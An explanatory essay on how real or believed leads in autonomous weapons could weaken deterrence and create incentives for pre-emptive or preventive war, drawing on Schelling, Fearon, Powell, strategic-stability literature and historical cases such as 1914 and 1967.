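# Autonomous weapons and first-strike incentives: how a believed military lead can weaken deterrence

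## Deterrence, stability and autonomous weapons: the basic ideas

Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. They are one military use of artificial intelligence (AI); others include software for finding targets, reading sensor data and advising commanders. Governments are reorganising their forces around this technology. Vincent (2026), for example, reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants a new command for autonomous warfare to reach initial operational capability by October 2027. One worry is that this competition could lead to war, because a state that believes it leads in military AI, or fears that it trails, may come to find attacking more attractive than waiting.

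Peace between armed rivals depends on each believing that the other could retaliate if attacked. Military AI can give one of them a lead, or make governments believe in a lead that does not exist. A state that thinks it is ahead may then expect only weak retaliation and be tempted to attack. Its rival, if it thinks it is behind, may expect to be attacked or to grow weaker the longer it waits, and so strike first or arm faster. If war follows, the side that starts to lose may turn to weapons of mass destruction because it has no other way left to hurt the winner.

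The steps in this argument do not all depend on one another. If leads in military AI turn out to be small, and both sides can see this, most of the argument weakens. But the leader's temptation to strike and the laggard's fear can each lead to war separately, so ruling out one does not rule out the other.

### Deterrence and what the attacker believes

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. Around 1960, the American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two ways to do this. In deterrence by punishment, the defender threatens to hurt something the attacker values, whether or not the attack succeeds; nuclear retaliation against cities is the standard example. In deterrence by denial, the defender threatens to defeat the attack itself, so that the attacker suffers the losses of a war and gains nothing. Minefields, air defences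 and a well-trained army on the border are examples.

A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows how both depend on belief. Let the attacker value its prize at 100, put the cost of fighting at 20 and put the damage from retaliation at 500. Write q for the chance it gives itself of seizing the prize and r for the chance it gives to retaliation. Attack then looks worthwhile when

100q > 20 + 500r

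If the attacker feels nearly sure of winning on the battlefield (q = 0.9), the left side comes to 90, and attack looks worthwhile only if r is below 0.14. At r = 0.5, the threat of punishment deters easily. If the attacker has no fear of retaliation (r = 0), attack looks worthwhile whenever q is above 0.2. In that case, a defence that persuades the attacker it has only a one in ten chance of winning will deter by denial alone.

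Both q and r are the attacker's beliefs, so the defender's real forces affect the decision only by shaping those beliefs. A government that has convinced itself that its new drone fleet makes q 0.9 will act on 0.9, even if the true figure is 0.1. Conversely, a secret weapon that would devastate the attacker doesn't deter it until it learns of the weapon. The argument therefore depends on perceived advantage, the lead that a state believes it or its rival has, whether or not the lead exists. A perceived advantage in military AI could both raise q and lower r.

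The figure for retaliation, r, depends on whether the attacker thinks the victim could respond and whether it thinks the victim would. A response is credible if the attacker believes the victim is both able and willing to carry it out. If the attacker puts ability and willingness at 0.9 each, r is 0.81. If willingness drops to 0.1, r falls to 0.09, which is below the threshold, even though the victim still has all its missiles. The *Introduction* to a *Texas National Security Review* roundtable on emerging technologies describes a real version of this worry, in which an attacker that uses only non-nuclear weapons against a rival's nuclear forces might expect the rival to hesitate to respond with nuclear weapons.

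The sum sets the value of waiting at zero, which is reasonable in quiet times. But a government that expects an attack next week, or a steep decline over the next decade, will put a negative value on waiting, and then even a bad war can look like the better choice. A state's first-strike incentive is the gain it expects from attacking first rather than waiting.

### Second-strike capability and mutual vulnerability

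During the 1950s, Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, pointed out that a surprise attack could destroy bombers on their bases. On this view, deterrence depends on the forces that would survive an attack, rather than on the total number of bombs and bombers, which had been the natural way to compare arsenals early in the nuclear age. The ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack is called second-strike capability. Two missile submarines that an enemy cannot find provide more of it than a thousand missiles standing in the open, all of which an enemy could destroy in one morning. This is why nuclear powers have spent money on submarines, mobile launchers and hardened silos.

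When both rivals have such forces, neither can escape devastation by striking first. Neither gains by acting quickly, and each knows this about the other, so both can wait through a tense week or check a radar alarm twice. A state may therefore be safer when its rival can destroy it, a conclusion most newcomers find perverse. Defending cities can do harm for the same reason. A missile defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survive a first strike, which gives its owner more reason to strike first and the rival more reason to fear that it will. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, trace the Cold War decisions to limit missile defences partly to scares about accidental nuclear war.

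Not everyone accepted mutual vulnerability. The *Introduction* reports the historian Francis Gavin's view that the United States never truly accepted that enemy nuclear weapons should deter it, and that its Cold War plans still aimed at winning. Mutual vulnerability also does not prevent every war. Two powers that both feel safe from nuclear attack may press each other harder below the nuclear level, which specialists call the stability-instability paradox. The same essay offers this paradox as one possible interpretation of the war in Ukraine, where Russia invaded and Western states armed Ukraine, while both sides avoided using nuclear weapons.

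If AI could help to find and destroy hidden nuclear forces, which is an open question, it would weaken the second-strike capability on which deterrence rests. The state of those forces also affects how governments use AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz argues that the more confident nuclear-armed states are in their ability to retaliate, the less likely they are to bring AI into their nuclear systems in dangerous ways. A state that fears for its deterrent has a motive to automate warning and response, which brings a risk of error. Horowitz acknowledges that the evidence is thin, since armed forces have hardly begun to integrate AI into nuclear systems.

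### Stability in a crisis and in an arms race

Strategists use "stability" for two conditions. The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, defined both in 1985 in passages that Altmann and Sauer quote. It described crisis stability as the degree to which the characteristics of strategic forces might reduce the incentives to start using nuclear weapons in a crisis. A weapon is destabilising if it adds significantly to those incentives, particularly the incentive "to attack quickly before there is much time to collect reliable information". More generally, crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis feels pressure to attack quickly.

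Missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target, show how hardware alone can create such pressure. Suppose two rivals each keep 100 missiles in silos, each missile carries ten warheads, and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying a silo. The attacker can then destroy all 100 of the other side's missiles with 20 of its own and have 80 left. If each missile carried only one warhead, the same attack would take 200 missiles, twice as many as the attacker has. Multiple warheads therefore increase the reward for striking first, even if neither government's intentions change. According to Altmann and Sauer, these missiles sharply increased fears of a first strike, and with them the pressure to "launch on warning", that is, to fire before the enemy's warheads arrived some 10 to 30 minutes later.

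Arms-race stability concerns developments over years, rather than the hours that matter for crisis stability. The Office of Technology Assessment defined it through "the effect of planned deployments on the scope and pace of the arms race". One side's deployment is destabilising if it is likely to prompt the other side to deploy in reply, and that reply is likely to prompt a still larger deployment by the first side. The situation is stable when a deployment does not set off this spiral. The spiral arises from the security dilemma, in which measures one state takes for its own safety make others less safe.

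A weapon can improve one kind of stability and harm the other. Missile submarines added another costly round to the arms race but made a first strike much less attractive. Altmann and Sauer point out that the two kinds of stability also affect each other: an arms race produced the multiple-warhead missiles that made crises more dangerous, and the fear of a first strike then gave both sides a motive to build new carriers such as the submarines.

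Deterrence and stability also apply to conventional weapons, which matters here because most autonomous weapons carry conventional explosives. For example, the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and aircraft at the end of the Cold War, committed its members in the preamble to eliminating the capability for surprise attack.

Opinions differ on what autonomous weapons would do to either condition. Altmann and Sauer concluded that such weapons would spread easily, drive an arms race and make crises harder to control. They considered no such weapon operational when they wrote, so their conclusion is a forecast by analogy with the Cold War and the use of remotely controlled drones. Horowitz notes that many of the more pessimistic arguments assume states will act against their own interests, since armed forces want systems that work and leaders want to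 keep control over escalation. He defines a stable situation as one in which war can still happen, but only if somebody deliberately chooses it.

### Pre-emptive and preventive attack

States that attack first out of fear may do so pre-emptively or preventively. A pre-emptive attack responds to an attack that the state believes is imminent. In June 1967, Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground after Egypt had massed troops in Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Historians still dispute whether Egypt meant to strike, but Israel's government acted as though war was close. A preventive attack responds to a shift in power that the attacker expects later. In June 1981, Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor because it feared the reactor might one day help Iraq build a nuclear bomb, although no Iraqi attack appeared imminent.

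Preventive and pre-emptive attacks are easy to confuse, partly because governments like to present preventive attacks as pre-emptive ones, which are easier to justify in law and to the public. Specialists also mix the terms. Horowitz describes stability as the absence of pressure for a "preventive" strike and, a few lines later, for a "preemptive" one. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better warning and forces that can survive a first strike remove the reason to pre-empt. They do much less to restrain a government that expects its rival's AI programme to leave it helpless in ten years and sees now as its last good chance to fight.

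### What counts as an autonomous weapon

International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely conflate neighbouring categories. The most widely quoted definition comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. This includes weapons that a human supervises and can stop.

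That text may soon be replaced. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. As of early December 2026, no revised version appears to be public, though one may exist, so the 2023 wording is still the one to use.

Automatic defences, such as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, come close to this definition. They have long been able to find and fire at targets unaided. Altmann and Sauer treat them only as precursors to autonomous weapons, because they repeat pre-programmed actions against objects in a narrow, predictable setting, whereas an autonomous weapon would operate for long periods in open surroundings and attack vehicles, buildings or people. The US Department of Defense, by contrast, counts such a gun as autonomous if it selects and engages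 targets by itself. But it exempts human-supervised systems for local defence against missiles and other materiel targets from the special approval by senior officials that it requires for most autonomous weapons.

A remotely piloted drone is steered by a person at a distance, who also decides when to fire. This control depends on a radio link, so jamming can disable the drone, and the time the signal takes to travel delays its response.

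Software that only advises commanders also leaves the choice to them. It may merge sensor data, flag possible targets and rank them. The directive classes weapons that use such functions as semi-autonomous, as long as an operator decides which targets to attack. The Pentagon says that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own. Yet its targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026 without public notice, looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should expressly cover the software that directs a force. Autonomy depends on what a system does, so a program that picks the target and orders the strike counts as autonomous even if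 the drone it sends is a simple machine.

A homing missile that switches on its seeker only after launch shows how hard it is to separate semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones. Suppose an operator selects a particular column of enemy tanks beyond the horizon and fires. Some minutes later the seeker switches on, detects what is in view and steers the missile into a tank that no human individually chose. The Department of Defense still classes the missile as semi-autonomous, provided that the tactics for its use make it as likely as possible that only the selected column will be in view. A particular formation of tanks counts as a target that an operator has selected, but "tanks of this model" does not. If the crew fires the same missile into a valley to hit any tank of that model, it is therefore working as an autonomous weapon.

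The hardware is the same in both shots. Only the tactics and intentions differ, and because a rival cannot photograph those from a satellite, a cautious one may well assume the worse case. Even friendly analysts struggle to count the autonomous weapons in use. CSIS states in one place that no one has fielded end-to-end autonomy on a drone, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.

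The argument about first strikes concerns above all the offensive use of autonomous weapons, as the directive defines them, because these weapons might let a government expect a quick victory with few losses. Advisory AI matters wherever it would change the expected result of an attack, for instance by locating missile launchers for other weapons to hit. Automatic defences matter where they could weaken retaliation, much as a thin missile shield would. Remotely piloted drones matter mainly as the baseline a state would use to judge what autonomy adds.

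## When fear of attack makes striking first seem rational

A government that expects nothing but losses from a war may still start one if it believes its rival is about to attack. The economist Thomas Schelling explained how in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with a story about a burglar. A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot first because he thinks the householder is about to shoot. He may also shoot first because he thinks the householder expects him to shoot and therefore has a reason to fire.

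Schelling had analyzed this problem in an earlier RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which gave it its name. The story requires that both men prefer that nobody shoots, since otherwise it describes ordinary aggression. It also requires that shooting first be better than waiting to be shot at, or neither man would have a reason to hurry.

### How much fear it takes

Suppose two states each choose whether to strike or wait. If both wait, each gets 0. All other outcomes are losses, and the table shows them for one state.

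| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **State waits** | 0 | −r |
| **State strikes** | −s | −b |

Here s is the state's loss from a war it starts, r its loss if the rival strikes first, and b its loss if both strike at once. (In the earlier sum on deterrence, r stood for the chance of retaliation.) Surprise gives an advantage if r is larger than b.

Let p be the chance that the state gives to an attack by its rival. If it waits, it loses r with probability p, so its expected loss is pr. If it strikes, it loses b when the rival was also attacking and s when the rival was not, which comes to pb + (1 − p)s. Striking is the smaller loss when

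pr > pb + (1 − p)s, or p > s / (s + r − b)

The fraction on the right is a threshold of fear that depends on the losses from two possible mistakes. A state that attacks a peaceful rival loses s, which it could have avoided. A state that waits when its rival attacks loses r when it could have lost only b, so its mistake adds r − b to its losses. Schelling states the same rule in terms of odds: a state does better to attack once the odds that its rival will attack exceed the loss from wrongly attacking divided by the added loss from wrongly waiting.

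With r = 100, s = 60 and b = 80, the threshold is 60/80, or 75 per cent, so a government must be fairly sure that an attack is coming before it strikes. If the advantage of moving first grows, so that s falls to 20 and b to 60 while r stays at 100, the threshold drops to 20/60, or 33 per cent. The government would then attack even if it thought peace was twice as likely as war.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody could measure the real ones. As in the earlier deterrence calculation, a government acts on the values it believes to be true. If it wrongly thinks striking first would bring it few losses, it may act on a threshold of 33 per cent when the true figure is 75.

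One side's fear can be enough to start a war. Suppose two states, A and B, both want peace, but each would strike first if it put the chance of being attacked above 33 per cent. A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that B will attack whatever A does, perhaps through an accident or a rogue commander, so A decides to strike. B puts the same kind of risk from A at only 10 per cent, which would not normally lead it to attack. But if B knows how frightened A is, it can work out that A will strike, and then B's best choice is to strike as well.

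### How small fears grow into large ones

Schelling found that fears well below the threshold could not reinforce each other until they caused a war, provided that both governments calculate coolly and know the same facts. If the risk of an unprovoked attack is below the threshold on both sides, both can see that neither has a reason to strike, and thinking further about what the other side believes doesn't change that. If the risk is above the threshold on either side, both attack, so there is no intermediate case in which fear of the other side's fear makes war only somewhat more likely.

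A spiral of mutual fear appears when fear changes how likely a government is to attack, instead of tipping a yes-or-no decision. A nervous householder is more likely to shoot, the burglar sees this and grows more nervous too, and so on. Schelling showed that an imperfect warning system can have the same effect even if everyone involved is calm. Radar operators may mistake a seagull for a bomber, or the reverse. A state that sees a greater risk of attack will demand less evidence before it "retaliates", so it will miss fewer real attacks but act on more false alarms. Each time it acts on a false alarm, it attacks a rival that had not attacked it. The rival is now in more danger, so it demands less evidence too.

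In a simplified version, each state's probability of attacking by mistake in a crisis is 2 per cent plus k times the probability it assigns to an attack by the other. Once both have adjusted to each other, the probability on each side is 2/(1 − k) per cent. That is 4 per cent when k is 0.5 and 20 per cent when k is 0.9. When k is 0.95 it reaches 40 per cent, which is above the lower of the two thresholds worked out earlier, so both states would attack on purpose. If k is 1 or more, the probabilities never settle. Schelling's equations are more elaborate, but in them the probabilities also either settle or keep rising, depending on how strongly each side reacts.

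He drew the odd conclusion from this that two rivals who posed an equal risk of deliberate attack might both be safer without warning systems, as long as each still preferred peace to a successful surprise attack. He saw that any bargain over warning systems would be hard to enforce, since neither side could check how much evidence the other's officers would wait for before acting. He also concluded that a state can gain by weakening its own capacity for surprise, if its rival can see this, because a rival with less to fear has less reason to shoot first.

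### Fear and greed

So far, s has been a loss. If a government believes it would gain from starting a war, s is negative, and attacking is the better choice even when p is zero. At s = −10, for example, a state does better by striking even when it is certain that its rival will not attack. Such a state acts from greed, so a believable promise not to attack, which would remove a frightened state's motive, does not restrain it. Only the prospect of heavier losses will deter it.

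A believed lead in autonomous weapons could act on both motives. The state that thinks it is ahead may lower its estimate of s, possibly below zero, while its rival may raise its estimate of r. If the cautious government with the 75 per cent threshold came to expect a loss of 160, up from 100, from a first strike by the other side's new drones, its threshold would fall to 60/140, or 43 per cent, even though its own forces and aims had not changed.

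Autonomous weapons might increase the advantage of striking first if large numbers of them could hit many targets before the defender had time to react, and they might also be tempting targets themselves. The National Interest's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014) describes a rival that wants to disable such weapons before their owner activates them and they become harder to find, which puts pressure on the owner to activate them early. The article also mentions weak points that would reward an early attack, such as a few exposed centres that program the weapons before a mission, though designers can in principle avoid these.

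### Whether more weapons make attack more likely

The simplest theory of deterrence implies that more weapons on both sides make war more destructive and therefore rarer. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, by the economists Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008, final version 2010), examines whether this still holds when fear is a motive for war. In their model, two armed groups repeatedly choose between peace and a surprise attack. Peace gives each group a steady income until the first attack. Chassang and Padro i Miquel call the gain from attacking a peaceful opponent the predatory motive (−s in the notation above) and the gain from attacking an opponent that is also attacking the pre-emptive motive (r − b).

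When both groups know exactly what peace is worth, only the predatory motive matters. Peace can last as long as s is positive, and extra weapons always help because they increase s. Chassang and Padró i Miquel then introduce what they call strategic risk, by giving each group its own slightly inaccurate reading of the value of peace. A group whose reading is only just high enough for peace knows the other's may be slightly lower, so between equals it has to treat an attack as about as likely as not. Peace between equals then survives only if s is greater than r − b, which means a threshold above 50 per cent. This holds however small the errors are. Two states with the threshold of 75 per cent would therefore stay at peace, and two with the threshold of 33 per cent would fight, although all four governments prefer peace.

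Under strategic risk, giving both sides more weapons can have opposite effects depending on how many they already have. The numbers in this table are invented, but they follow the pattern in the model.

| Arsenals on both sides | s | b | r | Threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30 | 40 | 60 | 60% | Peace |
| Medium | 40 | 60 | 120 | 40% | War |
| Very large | 190 | 195 | 200 | 97% | Peace |

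Every loss grows from one row to the next. In the middle row, the new weapons hurt the victim of a surprise attack much more than anyone else, so the gain from pre-empting rises faster than the loss from starting a war. In the last row, everyone loses almost everything no matter who begins, so there is little point in going first. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest that nuclear weapons have the effect shown in the last row, while semi-automatic guns may have the destabilising effect shown in the middle row. This could explain why nuclear arsenals seem to have kept the Cold War from becoming a direct war, while small arms fuel civil wars in Africa. This is their interpretation, which they did not test on data.

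In a related argument about missiles, Schelling had concluded that larger arsenals on both sides make it harder for either to gain a disarming lead, whether by building up or by cheating on a treaty. Suppose that a state needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one on the ground. If the defender starts with 200 missiles, the attacker needs just over 200 to bring it below 100. If the defender starts with 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it starts with 800, more than 2,400.

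It isn't clear where autonomous weapons would fit in the table. Armed with conventional explosives, they cannot threaten the near-total destruction described in the last row. If they mainly reward surprise, they belong in the middle row. If they mostly strengthen defences, they would reduce what a first strike can achieve and might not resemble either row.

### Unequal arsenals

Chassang and Padró i Miquel find that a military lead can sometimes help keep the peace rather than endanger it. When both groups know what peace is worth, unequal military strength always makes peace harder to keep, because the stronger side has more to gain from attacking. But under strategic risk, when neither side can be sure what the other will do, inequality can make peace easier to keep. The stronger side has little to fear from a surprise attack, and the weaker side would lose badly even if it struck first,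 so neither has much reason to pre-empt.

Unequal groups stay at peace if and only if both values of s (the loss from starting a war) are positive and their product exceeds the product of the two values of r − b (the saving from pre-empting). Suppose two equal groups would each lose 30 by starting a war and save 40 by pre-empting. They fight, because 30 × 30 = 900 is less than 40 × 40 = 1,600. Now suppose a leader would lose 10 by starting a war and save 5 by pre-empting, while the laggard would lose 80 and save 10. Peace holds, because 10 × 80 = 800 exceeds 5 × 10 = 50, even though the leader would lose less by starting a war than either of the equals.

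But the weaker side must keep enough weapons to make attacking it unprofitable. If the leader stood to gain from an attack instead of losing 10, it would attack even if the other side stayed calm. Chassang and Padró i Miquel therefore recommend "restrained superiority" rather than a monopoly of force.

The main difficulty in applying the model to autonomous weapons is that it assumes both groups know the size of both arsenals. A leader that overestimates its lead may expect to gain from an attack when it would not. A laggard that underestimates the same lead may still think striking first could save it. With both errors, inequality would still create greed without reducing the fear of attack. The model also leaves out bargaining, the decision to buy weapons, and the difficulty of committing not to exploit greater power later.

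A more threatening rival can provoke attack or deter it. In the bargaining model of *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020), aggression on one side encourages aggression on the other if the losses from war are fairly small and the first mover has a large advantage. Otherwise, a more aggressive rival makes a state more inclined to back down. The threshold shows why the first-mover advantage matters. If b is as large as r, striking first saves nothing even when an attack is certain, so fear of attack cannot justify it.

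### July 1914 and June 1967

In the summer of 1914, most of Europe's general staffs believed that attack would beat defence. Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia's larger but slower army was ready, and the plan required German troops to seize the Belgian city of Liège in the first days of the war. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July. Russia's leaders feared falling behind and ordered general mobilisation two days later. Each day of Russian mobilisation left Germany less time to defeat France, so waiting looked increasingly dangerous to Germany's leaders. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France on 3 August.

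The advantage of attacking was much smaller than the generals had thought. French offensives collapsed in August with enormous losses, and the German advance ended at the Marne in September. In terms of the game, governments had acted on far too low a value of s.

However, fear of an imminent attack explains the haste of the last week before the war better than it explains why the war happened. Austria-Hungary wanted a war with Serbia, and many historians hold that Germany's leaders had a preventive motive, preferring a general war in 1914 to one a few years later against a stronger Russia.

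In June 1967, striking first offered a real advantage. The crisis began in mid-May, when the Soviet Union wrongly told Egypt that Israel was massing troops against Syria. Egypt moved its army into Sinai, and Israel called up reserves that its economy could not spare for long. The two air forces were within minutes of each other, and most of Egypt's aircraft stood in the open. On 5 June, Israeli pilots destroyed roughly 300 of them and lost about 20 of their own. Historians report that Egyptian commanders had prepared an air attack for late May, but President Nasser called it off. This is close to the situation Schelling described, in which each side can disarm the other and has reason to suspect that the other is considering it.

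Even so, fear was not Israel's only motive. Israel had long said it would treat a closure of the Straits of Tiran as an act of war. Menachem Begin, who sat in the Israeli cabinet at the time, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troops in Sinai did not prove that Nasser was about to attack.

### How often states pre-empt

Reciprocal fear of attack appears to be a rare cause of war. The political scientist Dan Reiter looked for examples in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), counting a war as pre-emptive only if the attacker struck mainly because it expected to be attacked in the near future. This excludes wars of greed and preventive wars. According to a Carnegie Council essay, he found only three in a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967.

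Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, classed between 19 and 33 per cent of 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997 as pre-emptive or preventive, with 29 per cent as his best estimate. This looks very different from Reiter's figure, but Lindley counted the two types together because his data do not show how imminent the feared attack was. Most of his cases could be preventive, so his count does not refute Reiter's. It does suggest that fear of attack, whether imminent or not, starts many wars. On Lindley's figures, the states that started these wars had less than half the power of those they attacked, whereas states that attacked to overturn the existing order were usually at least twice as strong as their victims. This fits the idea that weakness, as well as strength, can drive a state to attack.

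Reiter argues that pre-emption is rare largely for political reasons. A state that strikes first looks like the aggressor, and it may lose allies and foreign support worth more than the military advantage. In October 1973, for example, hours before Egypt and Syria attacked, Israeli Prime Minister Golda Meir turned down her chief of staff's request for a pre-emptive air strike because she feared that Israel would lose American help. In the game, such losses raise s. The Carnegie Council essay gives a different reason, that rivals can rarely be certain whether each other's preparations are aggressive or defensive. In the game, this means that few governments ever reach a high enough p.

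The advantage of striking first may also have been too small in most crises to cause war by itself. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a set of course notes, makes this point but adds that even a small advantage reduces the bargaining range, the set of peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to war. Suppose two equal states dispute territory worth 100, and war would do damage worth 15 to each. Each expects 50 − 15 = 35 from fighting, so any division that gives both at least 35 can keep the peace. If striking first adds 10 to the attacker's expected share, each demands at least 45, and the range shrinks from 30 points to 10. It vanishes once the advantage exceeds 15. A smaller advantage still makes it easier for some other quarrel or miscalculation to end in war, an effect that doesn't show up in a count of purely pre-emptive wars.

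The strongest reply to Reiter is that pre-emption may have been rare because forces could survive a first strike and weapons were slow. Armies needed days or weeks to mobilise and advance, which gave the defender time to recover. Nuclear powers protected their missiles in submarines and hardened silos. Egypt built concrete shelters for its aircraft after Israel destroyed most of its air force on the ground in 1967, so by 1973 Israel could no longer expect to repeat that success.

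This reply is incomplete. Air forces stood exposed on their runways in many crises between the 1930s and the 1960s, yet governments hardly ever pre-empted, so political costs and uncertainty must also have helped restrain them. Those restraints would apply to a state with autonomous weapons too. The military restraints are less certain to last, because they depend on how much of a force survives the first strike and how long its owner has to respond, and faster weapons in larger numbers could reduce both.

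## Shifts in the balance of power and preventive war

A government that sees no attack coming may still start a war because it expects its rival to be stronger later. Many of the wars in Lindley's count may have begun this way. Any large lead in autonomous weapons is dangerous if such wars come from inequality in strength itself. But if they come from changes in relative strength, a lasting lead may be fairly safe, and the danger is greatest when a state is about to gain or lose a lead.

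### Equality or a clear leader

Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about whether rough equality or a clear leader is better for peace. Balance-of-power theorists favour equality, because a state that faces an equal has to moderate its demands. Arnold Wolfers, for example, thought that a balance restraining every nation might serve peace better in the long run than dominance by even a peace-loving one. Quincy Wright and John Mearsheimer applied the idea to pairs of rivals as well as to larger groups of states. Kenneth Waltz, the best-known theorist of this school, focused more on showing that states tend to restore a balance when one grows too strong, and that two great powers are more stable than several.

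A. F. K. Organski argued that war is less likely when one side is clearly stronger. In that case "the greatly stronger side need not fight at all to get what it wants", and the weaker side would be foolish to fight. In his power transition theory, the dangerous time comes when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the leader.

Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, points out that a state's decline has two opposite effects. A weaker state is more willing to accept any given demand, which is what Organski expected. But its rival knows this and demands more, as balance-of-power theorists fear. The statistical studies Powell collected do not show which effect is larger. Siverson and Tennefoss found equality of power more peaceful, while Kim and Moul found the opposite. Singer, Bremer and Stuckey found equality more peaceful in the nineteenth century and a clear leader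 more peaceful in the twentieth. Others found no significant relation.

### How a lead changes the terms of peace

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) argues that because war is costly for both sides, both would be better off agreeing beforehand to whatever the war would decide. In his example, two states can divide $100 or each pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting would leave each with $30 on average, so the bargaining range runs from $30 to $70.

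If one side's chance of winning rises to 70 per cent, fighting is worth $50 to the leader and $10 to the other side, so both prefer any split that gives the leader between $50 and $90 to fighting. The range is still $40 wide, but it has moved in the leader's favour. A lead that both sides recognise therefore changes the terms of a peaceful settlement, but both can still do better by settling than by fighting.

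Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational governments might still fight. They may have private information about their strength or willingness to fight, and a motive to bluff about it. They may also be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. He was less persuaded by a third explanation, that some disputed issues cannot be divided, because states can usually trade one issue against another.

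Powell's model shows how a military lead can result in war when states have private information. Both states know the leader's chance of winning and its present share of the disputed territory, but neither knows what a war would cost the other. Each thinks the other's cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to the full value of the territory. If the leader has a 70 per cent chance of winning and holds half the territory, it expects to gain from war when its cost is below 20 per cent of the territory's value. The risk of war is therefore 20 per cent if the laggard concedes nothing.

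The laggard can reduce that risk by giving up some territory. If war would cost it 80 per cent of the territory's value, its best offer is another tenth of the territory, which halves the risk to 10 per cent. If war would cost it less than 60 per cent, it does better to concede nothing. Averaged over all possible costs, the risk of war is 16 per cent. In general, if d is the gap between a state's chance of winning and its share of the territory, the risk is d − d² until d reaches one half, and 25 per cent after that.

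| Chance of winning | Share of territory | Gap | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 50% | 0.2 | 16% |
| 50% | 90% | 0.4 | 24% |

Both equal and very unequal states can therefore be at peace or close to war, depending on whether the distribution of benefits matches the distribution of power. Powell suggests this could explain the contradictory statistics, since most of the studies did not account for how satisfied each state was with what it had. He acknowledges that nobody has a good way to measure that satisfaction. The 25 per cent ceiling comes from his assumption about costs, but the result that war is least likely when power and benefits match holds much more widely.

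On this account, a lead in autonomous weapons is most dangerous when it appears faster than states can negotiate a response. Within a year, a new weapon could raise a government's estimate of its chances of winning a war, while borders and alliances usually change slowly. Powell also assumes that both sides agree on who would win. If each state in Fearon's example felt certain of victory, each would demand at least $80 of the $100, and no split could satisfy both.

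### Why a rising state's promises do not prevent war

Powell's model keeps military strength fixed. Fearon also examined what happens when both sides know it is about to change. A rising state wants to avoid an attack while it is still weak, so it has good reason to offer concessions now and promise moderation later. But once it is stronger, it can demand more, and its rival will do better to give way than to fight. The rising state's inability to commit to not exploiting its greater power is called a commitment problem.

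An example shows how a shift in power can cause a war that neither side wants. Two states divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. A war this year decides who gets both prizes, and a war next year decides only who gets the second. The declining state loses c whenever it fights. The rising state has a 0.3 chance of winning a war this year and a 0.7 chance next year.

If the declining state fights now, it has a 0.7 chance of winning both prizes, which is worth 1.4 − c. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole first prize this year, worth 1. Next year it could expect only 0.3 − c from fighting, so the rising state has no reason to offer it more than that. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.3 − c, and the declining state attacks. If the rising state could commit to handing over slightly more than an extra 0.1 next year, both states would be better off at peace.

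If the rising state's chance of winning goes up only to 0.5, peace is worth as much as 1.5 − c to the declining state, so a deal exists. Slowing the shift can also make a deal possible. Suppose there are three yearly prizes and the rising state's chance goes from 0.4 to 0.7. If it reaches 0.7 by the second year, the declining state can expect 1.8 − c from immediate war and at most 1.6 − c from peace. If it reaches 0.55 in the second year and 0.7 only in the third, peace is worth up to 1.9 − c, more than immediate war is worth.

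A steady lead gives neither side this reason to fight. In the two-year example, a leader whose chance of winning stays at 0.9 can expect 1.8 − c from war and up to 1.9 − c from peace. But the size of the lead matters once the leader expects it to shrink. As long as c is small, the declining state attacks if it expects its rival's chance of winning to more than double. A rise from 0.1 to 0.3 therefore leads to war, while a rise twice as large, from 0.5 to 0.9, does not. Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, likewise notes that in the standard models, war is more attractive to the declining state the weaker the rising state is at the start.

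War can also be too costly to fight, however fast the balance is shifting. The declining state can get the whole first prize, worth 1, by staying at peace. If the cost of war, c, is more than 0.4, fighting is worth less than 1, so even the jump from 0.3 to 0.7 does not lead to war. A rival with a second-strike capability can impose a far higher cost.

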